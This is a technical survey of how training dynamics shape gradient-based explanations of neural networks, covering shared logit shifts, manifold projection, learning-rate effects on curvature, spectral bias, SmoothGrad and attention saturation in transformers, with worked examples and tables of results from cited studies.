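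Real data usually vary a little in most directions, and training changes the weights slowly where the variation is small. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) proved this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. The direction with the most variance limits the step size, which slows learning in the others. If a direction's standard deviation is 1% of the largest, learning there is roughly 10,000 times slower. In their illustration, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from insects, but only the presence of a beak separates the rest. An explanation computed too early in training would understate the beak's importance. They recommend second-order optimisers, which correct for these differences in scale.

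### A shift shared by all the logits

Logit gradients can also be arbitrary along directions in which the data do vary. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalise the shared shift in linear models by adding the same function g(x) to every class's logit. This changes every logit gradient by ∇g(x), which can be any vector. The probabilities stay the same at every input because softmax divides exp(fᵢ) by the sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes, so the shared factor exp(g(x)) cancels.

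As with the manipulated bank model, this shows that misleading gradients can exist but doesn't show that training produces them. As in linear models, the average of the last layer's class weight vectors stays at its random starting value. With 100 classes and independent starting weights, this average is about a tenth as long as one class's starting vector. The part of the logits that all classes share is this average multiplied by the features in the last hidden layer. Ordinary training therefore leaves an arbitrary shift, but probably a small one. Subtracting the mean logit before differentiating removes it.

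Off-data changes and shared shifts need different remedies:

| Explanation | Affected by off-data changes to the model | Affected by a shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | yes | yes |
| Gradient of the probability, or of the logit minus the mean logit | yes | no |
| Logit gradient projected onto the data directions | no | yes |

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, extend the idea to networks whose raw output passes through a fixed decoding step. A network that predicts a direction, for example, may output a vector whose length the decoder discards. In synthetic images where one half affected only this length, standard attribution assigned up to 72% of its total to that half. But ignoring what the decoder discards was not enough to find the important pixels. In an experiment on 3D pose, deleting the pixels ranked highest by their full method moved the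 prediction 13.8° further on average than deleting those ranked highest by a simpler score that also ignored the discarded information.

#### Gradients as a model of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why ordinary logit gradients look structured if they could be arbitrary. They treated exp(fᵢ(x)), after normalisation, as a probability density for images of class i, which makes the logit gradient the gradient of the log density. They hypothesised that this gradient looks structured when the density resembles the real distribution of images.

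They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made the density fit the data better (score matching) or worse (anti-score matching). A third penalty simply kept gradients small. They generated images by following each network's gradients, then measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class:

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
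|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Small gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradients from score matching and the small-gradient penalty also looked cleaner and were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without lowering accuracy. This supports the hypothesis, but the small-gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images even though it doesn't fit a density, so smoother gradients may explain part of the improvement.

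Gradients from these two networks identified unimportant pixels for the standard network better than its own gradients did. Similar networks may use similar features, so a cleaner gradient from one can predict how another responds to large changes. But this also means a gradient can score well on a removal test by reflecting information about the images that isn't specific to the model being explained.

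### Gradients and the data manifold

Images may lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface called the data manifold, though they do not lie in a flat subspace. The tangent space at each image contains the directions that stay on this surface. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt and colleagues propose that explanations are more meaningful when they lie closer to the tangent space.

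To know the tangent space exactly, they used a generative model to produce handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels on a 10-dimensional surface. They trained a convolutional network on these and measured how much of each explanation's length lay in the tangent space. Squaring the average fractions gives the approximate shares of squared length:

| Explanation | Fraction of length | Approximate share of squared length |
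|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 10% |
| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

About 90% of the ordinary gradient's squared length was therefore off the manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also found that loss gradients often point away from the manifold.

If frozen weights fully explained this result, the tangent share would rise as the trained weights grow. It rose early in training but then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. One likely reason is that the manifold is curved, so a direction perpendicular to it at one image can lie along it at another. Training can then change the weights in that direction, and feature leakage can add to the off-manifold gradient.

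Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proved in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that a gradient lies mostly in the tangent space exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. Small noise u changes the output by about ∇f·u. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² per coordinate, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖² for the full noise and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for its off-manifold part, where ∇f_off is the off-manifold component of the gradient. Dividing the second by the first gives the off-manifold share of the squared gradient norm, so the two properties are equivalent.

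They showed experimentally that training can change this share. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of robustness penalty and estimated the tangent spaces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no penalty, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. Stronger penalties first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold and accuracy fell too. At intermediate penalty strengths, the gradients looked most like those of a separate generative model.

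They suggest that this happens because reducing sensitivity along the manifold makes it harder to fit the labels, while reducing it off the manifold does not. They also state a theorem that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie only on the signal, meaning the part of the image left after removing everything independent of the label. Suppressor variables are a counterexample, because this definition excludes them from the signal but the best classifier still needs them. The theorem needs a further condition, such as the excluded part being independent of the label once the signal is known.

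### Does projection make gradients more faithful?

Anders and colleagues propose projecting each gradient onto the tangent space. In their bank example, this gives the original and manipulated models the same explanation, in which gender again ranks first. They also manipulated image classifiers so that the explanations showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. Projection made the explanations of the original and manipulated networks similar again, and less noisy. The method can require a lot of computation. Estimating the tangent spaces for CIFAR-10 took 48 hours on four graphics processors.

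A cleaner look is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful to the classifier. In one of Bordt and colleagues' user studies, participants judged the tangent part of an attribution more structured than the perpendicular part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never judged the perpendicular part more structured. But a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it is unrelated to the classifier.

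Removal tests have a similar problem. On the generated digits, Bordt and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network to see how much accuracy fell. A ranking that used only the tangent space, not the classifier, did better than every explanation method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out another weakness in tests that skip the retraining. The altered images are unlike the training data, so a change in output may only reflect the network's poor performance on unusual inputs.

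Projection changes what each coordinate of the gradient measures. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space and eⱼ the direction that changes only pixel j. Coordinate j of the projected gradient is ∇f·(Peⱼ), the effect of the change along the manifold that is closest to changing pixel j alone. For a small change that stays on the manifold, the raw and projected gradients predict the same effect. Projection is therefore useful for estimating how realistic changes would affect the output, but it hides real sensitivity to unrealistic ones.

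Projection can also give credit to an input that the model ignores. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, projection turns the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1/2, 1/2). This makes the explanation stable under retraining, but an auditor could no longer tell whether the model uses x₁, x₂ or both. If x₁ is gender and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, that difference may matter legally.

On a curved manifold, projection can remove a correct explanation entirely. Bordt and colleagues constructed data on a closed curve that runs along x₁ for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, and the gradient of a maximum-margin network points along x₁ everywhere. On about half the data, this gradient is perpendicular to the curve, so projecting it onto the curve gives zero.

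When the data lie in a known linear subspace, we can change the model instead of projecting its gradient. We set to zero the components of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the subspace, which training leaves unchanged. The model's outputs on the data stay the same, and its raw gradient there now equals the original model's projected gradient. This gradient also accurately describes the new model's local sensitivity, because the model no longer responds to small changes orthogonal to the subspace.

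## Learning rate, curvature and noisy gradients

The size of the input change that a gradient can describe depends on input curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. Training with large steps seems to make gradient explanations more stable, but the theory behind this mostly gives limits on the gradient's length, and the direct evidence comes from one recent set of experiments.

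### How far a gradient reaches

If a model's output f is smooth, then for a small change δ in the input,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where the input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. A gradient explanation uses only the middle term. If no eigenvalue of H exceeds λ in size near x, the error from ignoring curvature is at most ½λr² for a change of length r.

Suppose the score is 5 and the gradient has length 1. If the model were linear, a change of length 5 would bring the score to zero. With λ = 0.02, curvature can move the actual score at most 0.25 from zero, so the gradient is a good guide to what would reverse the decision. With λ = 1, curvature can move it by up to 12.5, and the gradient is almost useless for changes of that size.

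High curvature also lets a small change in the input reverse the feature ranking. In the earlier example f(x) = x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁), the curvature reaches 1,000. At x₁ = 0 the gradient is (0, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.016 lowers the output by about 0.1 but changes the gradient to about (−10, 1), which reverses the ranking.

ReLU networks are a special case because their logits are piecewise linear. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that the input Hessian is zero inside each linear region and concentrates on the boundaries, where neurons switch on or off. The stability of an explanation therefore depends on how close the input is to these boundaries and how much the gradient jumps across them, so an explanation can be unstable even at an input where the second derivative is zero.

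### The edge of stability

Most theorems about implicit bias assume gradient flow, with infinitely small steps. Real training takes steps of finite size η, which rules out some solutions. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in parameter space is approximately ½as², where s is the displacement from the minimum and a is the curvature. Each step multiplies s by 1 − ηa. If a = 20 and η = 0.09, this factor is −0.8, so the parameters overshoot the minimum but still approach it. If η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each overshoot is larger than the last. Steps become unstable when a exceeds 2/η.

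Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, while training on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss kept falling, though unevenly. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again to the new threshold. The sharpness of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitely small steps rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Large steps therefore keep training out of sharply curved regions that gradient flow would enter.

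Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness tends to rise. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and explains rigorously why training on it ends with sharpness close to 2/η.

The threshold is less informative for ordinary training. With small random batches, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches lower it. With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops late in training because the loss is flatter where predictions are confident, so a low final value may reflect larger margins instead of a smoother function. Flatness is also a limited guide to good solutions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies networks whose sharpness is at most 2/η and concludes that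 learning with them gets much harder as the number of input dimensions grows.

### From parameters to inputs

Sharpness measures how the loss curves as the parameters change, whereas an explanation depends on how the output responds to the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the two through the first layer, which multiplies inputs by weights. Let W₁ be the first-layer weights and g the derivative of the output with respect to W₁x. The derivative with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, which has length ‖g‖·‖x‖. The input gradient is W₁ᵀg, which has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖. It follows that

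‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖.

At a solution with zero squared loss, the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters equals the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. A flat solution must therefore have small input gradients at the training points, unless the first-layer weights are large or the inputs are small. Ma and Ying compared many solutions for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and found that the sizes of the parameter and input gradients were strongly correlated. Both tended to be small after training with large learning rates and small batches.

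Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, derived a similar bound that uses every layer. They studied the average squared length of the logit gradients, which they call geometric complexity. It equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the AGOP. Their argument starts from an earlier result that gradient descent with step size η approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

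L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where L is the original loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to the parameters. The extra term favours regions where the loss changes slowly. For this pressure to shorten the input gradients too, two conditions must hold. Gradients from different examples and classes must not cancel too much in ∇L, and the factor linking parameter gradients to input gradients must not shrink too quickly during training.

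In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates and smaller batches led to shorter input gradients and higher test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss. But the gradients also got shorter as label noise increased, so short gradients are not reliable evidence of a good model.

These bounds limit the gradient's length, while a ranking depends on its direction.

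#### Step size can reverse a ranking

A small calculation shows that step size can affect the ranking too. Take a diagonal network with weights βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, one training example with inputs (1, 2) and label 1, and half the squared error as the loss. At zero error, the sharpness is the squared length of the parameter gradient, which is at least 2|β₁| + 8|β₂|. This gives:

| Input gradient | Lowest possible sharpness | Largest stable step |
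|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | 3.33 | 0.6 |
| (0.75, 0.125) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Gradient flow from very small, equal weights approaches the first solution, in which only x₂ matters. With a step size of 0.8, every stable solution gives x₁ at least six times the weight of x₂. The flattest solution has the longest gradient in the table. Ma and Ying's bound does not rule this out because it assumes that every input connects to every hidden unit, which is not true of a diagonal network.

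In an ordinary linear model with squared loss, step size has no such effect. The sharpness depends only on the inputs, so all solutions with zero error are equally stable.

### An experiment on learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, studied whether larger learning rates make explanations more stable. They state a proposition that a larger constant learning rate leads, on average, to lower input curvature. It assumes that stochastic gradient descent is near convergence and stable, that the loss has second derivatives, and that a signal-to-noise ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises. This ratio is

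c(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁(x)‖² / (‖θₗ‖² ‖∇ₓhₗ₋₁(x)‖²),

where hₗ₋₁ is the input to layer l and θₗ is that layer's weights. The first term is ‖x‖²/‖W₁‖², the same factor as in Ma and Ying's bound. The researchers checked the assumption only on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, where the ratio rose with the learning rate.

In the proof, the total parameter curvature is at most 2/η, and the input curvature times c(x) is at most the total parameter curvature. The input curvature is therefore at most 2/(ηc(x)), and this bound falls as η rises.

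But a lower ceiling does not guarantee lower curvature. If c = 1, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 400 to 4, but the curvature could still rise from 2 to 3. According to the proof, the gap between the curvature and its ceiling also shrinks as the learning rate rises. That does not rule this case out, because the gap here shrinks from 398 to 1 even though the curvature rises.

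The proof also approximates the input Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is built from first derivatives. For a model with one output and squared loss, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the squared length of the input gradient, so the result again concerns the gradient's length. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for ReLU networks. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) shows that a related assumption, that small parameter changes always cause proportionally small changes in the loss gradient, cannot hold uniformly for these networks. The proposition gives a reason to expect the effect, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

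#### How they measured sensitivity

The researchers explained the log-probability of the predicted class. For each image, they searched for a small perturbation that changed the direction of the explanation as much as possible. They scaled the original and perturbed explanations to length 1 and measured sensitivity as the distance between them, minus a small penalty for any change in the log-probabilities. Without the penalty, sensitivity is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the explanations. It is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses.

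This measure ignores the gradient's length, unlike the proposition, so the two can differ even in a linear model with two classes. In that model, the log-probability is curved, but its gradient always points in the same direction, so the sensitivity is zero.

#### Results

They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, a ten-class image dataset. The sensitivities below are averages over 500 images, with their spreads:

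| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 67 ± 1% | 0.11 ± 0.1 |
| High learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 73 ± 1% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 66 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 68 ± 1% | 0.08 ± 0.0 |
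| Penalty on input gradients | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 74 ± 2% | 0.08 ± 0.1 |
| Smooth activation during training | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 63 ± 2% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 59 ± 1% | 0.06 ± 0.0 |

For the ResNet-50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, which is equivalent to reducing the angle from about 36° to 6°. The vision transformer was already much less sensitive, so it had less room to improve. Its output layer also needed a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

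A higher learning rate adds no computation to a training step. The penalty on input gradients gave slightly higher accuracy but made training about four times slower. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation, which also affects feature choice, both need an extra forward and backward pass. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the benefit often does not extend to explanations based on attention weights.

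The comparison favours the high learning rate in that the other methods all used the low rate, partly because several of them failed to train at higher rates. For the ResNet-50, the low rate is a hundred times smaller than the high one and produces a network that is six percentage points less accurate. The researchers stopped training at similar training losses, but this does not separate the effect of curvature from that of learning better features. The benefit also has a limit, since sensitivity rose again at excessively high rates.

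The search may also have missed the worst perturbations. When the researchers used random perturbations, the high-rate ResNet-50 had an average sensitivity of 0.15, above the 0.10 that the search had found. Worst-case sensitivity cannot be lower than the average over perturbations of the same size, so either the random perturbations were larger or the search, which took only ten small steps, was too weak.

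Results on smaller datasets were mixed. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.18. For integrated gradients on the same network, sensitivity rose from 0.11 to 0.14. For a small vision transformer on STL10, which has few labelled images, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

### Spectral bias

Training time can also affect how noisy a gradient looks. Neural networks tend to learn patterns in which the output changes slowly with the input (low frequencies) before patterns in which it changes rapidly (high frequencies). This tendency is called spectral bias.

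Lazy training offers a simple explanation for this. Under the squared loss, a lazy network learns each frequency at a rate proportional to its kernel's strength at that frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their work on the complexity of explanations, use the similarity between ReLU networks' kernels and the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|). With one input, the Laplace kernel's strength at frequency ω is proportional to 1/(1 + ω²), so a pattern with frequency 100 takes about 5,000 times as long to learn as one with frequency 1.

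Differentiation has the opposite effect, because it multiplies each component's amplitude by its frequency. Suppose the target is sin(x) + 0.05 sin(100x). The second term accounts for 0.25% of the variance, but the derivative is cos(x) + 5 cos(100x), in which the fast component is five times as large as the slow one.

One unit of time is how long the error at frequency 1 takes to shrink by a factor of e. At time 10, the model explains about 99.75% of the variance, and the fast component of its gradient is 1% as large as the slow one. At time 5,000, it explains about 99.97%, but the fast component is 3.2 times as large as the slow one. The model's predictions barely change between these times, but its gradient changes from a smooth function of the input to a rapidly fluctuating one.

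The later gradient accurately describes its model, but it also describes the data only if the fast component of the labels is real, rather than noise that the network has memorised.

### High frequencies in ReLU networks

In the same work, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that grainy maps reflect a real dependence on high frequencies. They relate how sharply the network's output changes with pixel values to how sharply its gradient map changes from one pixel to the next. They prove that the high-frequency parts of the output and the gradient map are proportional for data such as images, in which nearby pixels are strongly correlated.

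They summarise the graininess of a map by its expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. A map with finer detail has a higher expected frequency. To test the theory, they replaced ReLU with the smoother function (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz)), which approaches ReLU as β grows, and kept the rest of the architecture the same. Expected frequency rose with β on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

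This is good evidence that ReLU's sharp transitions contribute to the noise in gradient maps, but the noise can have other causes. The minimum-L2 linear model with a thousand inputs also has a noisy map, even though the map is perfectly stable.

Training can therefore affect graininess and sensitivity differently. In the 2025 experiments, the learning rate changed the shape of the map's frequency spectrum but not the overall behaviour of its high-frequency end. This is compatible with the later finding that a higher learning rate makes explanations more stable, because the spectrum describes variation between pixels within one map, while stability refers to how little the map changes between nearby inputs.

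### What smoothing costs

SmoothGrad reduces graininess by averaging gradients over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average equals the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, in which each component of frequency ω is multiplied by exp(−σ²ω²/2). In the sine example, σ = 0.03 reduces the fast component of the gradient from 5 to 0.06 and barely changes the slow one. The smoothed gradient better predicts the effect of input changes much larger than 0.03, but it hides the model's sensitivity to smaller ones.

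Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the two models' gradients the explanation gap. They define it as the squared distance between the original and smoothed gradients, integrated over the inputs. Because many explanation methods don't construct the smoothed model explicitly, they estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency. Their results for convolutional networks on Imagenette, multiplied by 10,000, include:

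| Explanation | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smooth network: expected frequency | Smooth network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The smooth network's raw gradient is less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and it has no explanation gap because it describes the network itself. But using it means replacing the ReLU network with a different model. Among networks trained until their learning curves levelled off, the smoother ones had lower validation accuracy.

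Expected frequency is only a rough proxy for the gap. Moving every highlighted region to the wrong part of the image would leave the expected frequency unchanged, so the estimated gap would be zero.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied another kind of stability, whether explanations stay the same when the training data change. They proved an upper bound on this instability that falls as SmoothGrad's noise increases. Their upper bound on the distance between the smoothed and raw gradients is proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values. The random perturbation has roughly this length, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with σ = 0.1. SmoothGrad can therefore average over points far from the original image even when each pixel changes only slightly.

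Upper bounds alone do not establish a trade-off, but Ye and Farnia's experiments found one. For example, networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet had more similar SmoothGrad maps than raw gradient maps, but the smoothed maps could differ considerably from the raw ones. Ye and Farnia recommend putting fidelity first when debugging a particular model, which corresponds to finding used features, and stability first when looking for patterns in the data, which corresponds to finding available features.

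### Stable explanations can still mislead

An explanation can be stable without being useful. In the 2026 experiments, replacing a trained ResNet-50's ReLUs with a smooth activation reduced sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes. A method that returns the same map for every image would also have zero sensitivity.

Accurate models can have the same problem. The margin-maximising network in the ten-coordinate example would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, despite its feature leakage.

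A model needs some curvature to give instance-specific explanations. Suppose the gradient has length a at both (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …), and is nonzero only in each input's signal coordinate. The gradient then changes by √2·a over the distance of √2 between the inputs, so its average rate of change is at least a. A model whose curvature stays below a cannot have both gradients.

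## Softmax attention in transformers

A transformer's attention layers select which parts of each input to use. In several simplified models, training provably pushes attention towards selecting each part either fully or not at all. The gradient should then reflect the selected content but little of the features that caused the selection. This prediction about gradients is an inference, because the theorems concern weights, and tests on language models only partly support it.

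A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. An attention layer gives each token t an attention score aₜ, which measures how well the token's key matches a query. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights,

sₜ = exp(aₜ) / Σᵤ exp(aᵤ),

which are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors, which carry their content, weighted by sₜ. Keys, queries and values are all learned linear functions of the token vectors.

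### Max-margin token selection

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied a single attention layer with fixed output weights v and a trainable query p. Let gₜ = v·xₜ be the logit the model would give if token t had all the attention, and let kₜ be the token's key, so that aₜ = p·kₜ. The model's logit is f = Σₜ sₜgₜ. This is an average of the gₜ, so the loss on an example is lowest when the token with the best gₜ for the correct label has all the weight. No finite p achieves this, so p keeps growing, as the weights of a linear classifier do on separable data. The direction it can approach solves

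minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_selected − kₜ) ≥ 1 for every other token t in every example.

In softmax attention, the margin separates selected tokens from the rest, not classes as in linear classification. This margin comes from the exponentials in the softmax, so the results hold for any smooth, strictly decreasing loss, including a linear one.

The guarantees for gradient descent need further conditions. If all the other tokens in each example are equally bad, p grows without limit from any starting point. With only one training example, its direction also converges to the max-margin solution. In general, training can select a locally optimal token, which has a better gₜ than the tokens that meet its margin constraint exactly. This token may not be the best in the example. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved convergence to such a solution when p starts large enough and close enough to its direction.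 They also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes, and its attention maps became sparser as the key-query weights grew.

In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to self-attention, in which the query also comes from the input. With a single key-query matrix, the margin problem minimises the sum of that matrix's squared entries. With separate key and query matrices, as in real transformers, it minimises the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours low rank. They also found that a nonlinear layer after the attention can make training select several tokens in fixed proportions. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) covers a broader family of training algorithms, and *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) covers models whose token vectors are also trained.

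Attention does not always keep sharpening. In the setting of *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), attention nearly stops changing after an early phase of training, and only the final linear layer goes on to maximise a margin.

### What the gradient misses

Suppose the attention score is aₜ = q·xₜ for some fixed direction q. Differentiating f with respect to token t gives

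∂f/∂xₜ = sₜv + sₜ(gₜ − f)q.

The first term is the effect of changing the token's content, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the token gets. When one token has nearly all the weight, f nearly equals that token's gₜ, so its second term vanishes while its first term approaches v. For every other token, sₜ is close to zero, so both terms vanish.

With two tokens, the second term for token 1 is s₁s₂(g₁ − g₂)q. The factor s₁s₂ is the derivative of the attention weight with respect to the score. It is about 0.1 when the scores differ by 2 and about 0.0003 when they differ by 8.

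For example, let each token have a content coordinate, which sets gₜ, and a selector coordinate, which sets aₜ. Token 1 has content 5 and token 2 has content −5. Token 2's selector is 0, so token 1's selector equals the gap between the scores:

| Gap | Logit | Derivative for token 1's content | Derivative for token 1's selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

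At a gap of 2, the selector has the largest derivative. At a gap of 8, its derivative is about 300 times smaller than the content's. But replacing token 1 with a token whose selector is −8 moves the attention to token 2 and changes the logit from 5 to −5. The change estimated from the gradient is only 0.05.

The gradient correctly measures local sensitivity but misses a feature the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this saturation and recommends integrated gradients, whose path includes less saturated points. At a gap of 8, input times gradient attributes 0.03 of the logit of 5 to token 1's selector, while integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline attribute 0.86 to it.

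How much an explanation misses depends on when training stops. With fixed output weights and a loss with constant slope, the gap grows at a rate proportional to s₁s₂, so growing from 0 to 8 takes about 270 times as long as growing from 0 to 2. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats the softmax's vanishing derivatives as a training problem and modifies the softmax to make them larger.

### How sharp attention becomes in training

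Real transformers train values and attention scores together. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed this for a simplified layer whose scores and value vectors are all free parameters. A token with an above-average value gains attention, and the extra attention makes its value grow faster. They proved that under gradient flow on the logistic loss, starting from equal scores, all the weight ends up on the token whose value vector initially pointed furthest in the useful direction. Convergence can be slow, since their bound on the other tokens' relative weights falls only like 1/log t. With the squared loss, the training signal runs out sooner, so attention sharpens only partly.

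In another experiment, transformers were trained on sequences in which every token reveals the label. With one layer and one attention head (a unit that larger models run several of in parallel), changing a single token could easily reverse the prediction. The effect faded with more heads and layers. A gradient explanation of the small model would probably highlight the few tokens that get the attention and leave out others that predict the label equally well. If which tokens get the attention depends on the starting weights, as in the theorem, retraining from different weights could change the explanation.

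Softmax itself seems to contribute to this concentration. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one using softmax attention and the other using sigmoid attention, which does not force the weights to add up to 1. The softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their weight on a single token.

However, a low training loss does not guarantee saturation. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) derives the training dynamics of a one-layer model with orthogonal tokens. Before saturation, the output weights grow like log t, and the score gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens grows like r(log t)², where r is the key-query learning rate divided by the output-value learning rate. If the output weights learn quickly, they remove most of the loss before attention has sharpened,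 much as learning one feature can leave little gradient for learning another. In simulations that all reached a loss near zero, attention ranged from almost uniform at r = 0.01 to almost entirely on the relevant tokens at r = 100.

In real tasks, they multiplied only the key-query learning rate, by 20 to 100. The last two columns give the share of examples in which a large part of the attention fell on tokens that people had marked as relevant:

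| Task | Test score, standard | Test score, faster key-query | Relevant attention, standard | Relevant attention, faster key-query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.7% | 43.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.7% | 76.9% |
| Hate speech | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0% | 43.5% |

Vashisht and Ramaswamy did not measure input gradients. But the formula above implies that two models with nearly the same accuracy could have very different gradients, and that the model with sharper attention could have the weaker gradient for the selecting features.

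### Explanations made from attention weights

Some explanations of transformers are maps of the attention weights. Higher learning rates often fail to stabilise these maps, although they do stabilise input gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this using the entropy of the weights, −Σₜ sₜ log sₜ, where sₜ is the weight on token t. Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and largest when all tokens have equal weight. They prove that the higher the minimum entropy a layer can reach, the less its attention weights can change. With two tokens, if entropy can fall to zero, the weights can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the minimum entropy keeps every weight at or below 0.6, the largest possible distance is 0.28.

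According to one bound, the minimum attention entropy falls roughly exponentially as the key-query weights grow. In one set of experiments, these weights grew with the learning rate. A change in training that makes input gradients more stable can therefore make attention maps less stable.

The proposition limits how far attention weights can move, but not how small an input change can move them. In a saturated layer, most small input changes barely affect the attention weights. But larger key-query weights also make attention switch more abruptly between two tokens with nearly equal scores. We might therefore expect low-entropy attention maps to be stable on most inputs and to change abruptly on a few.

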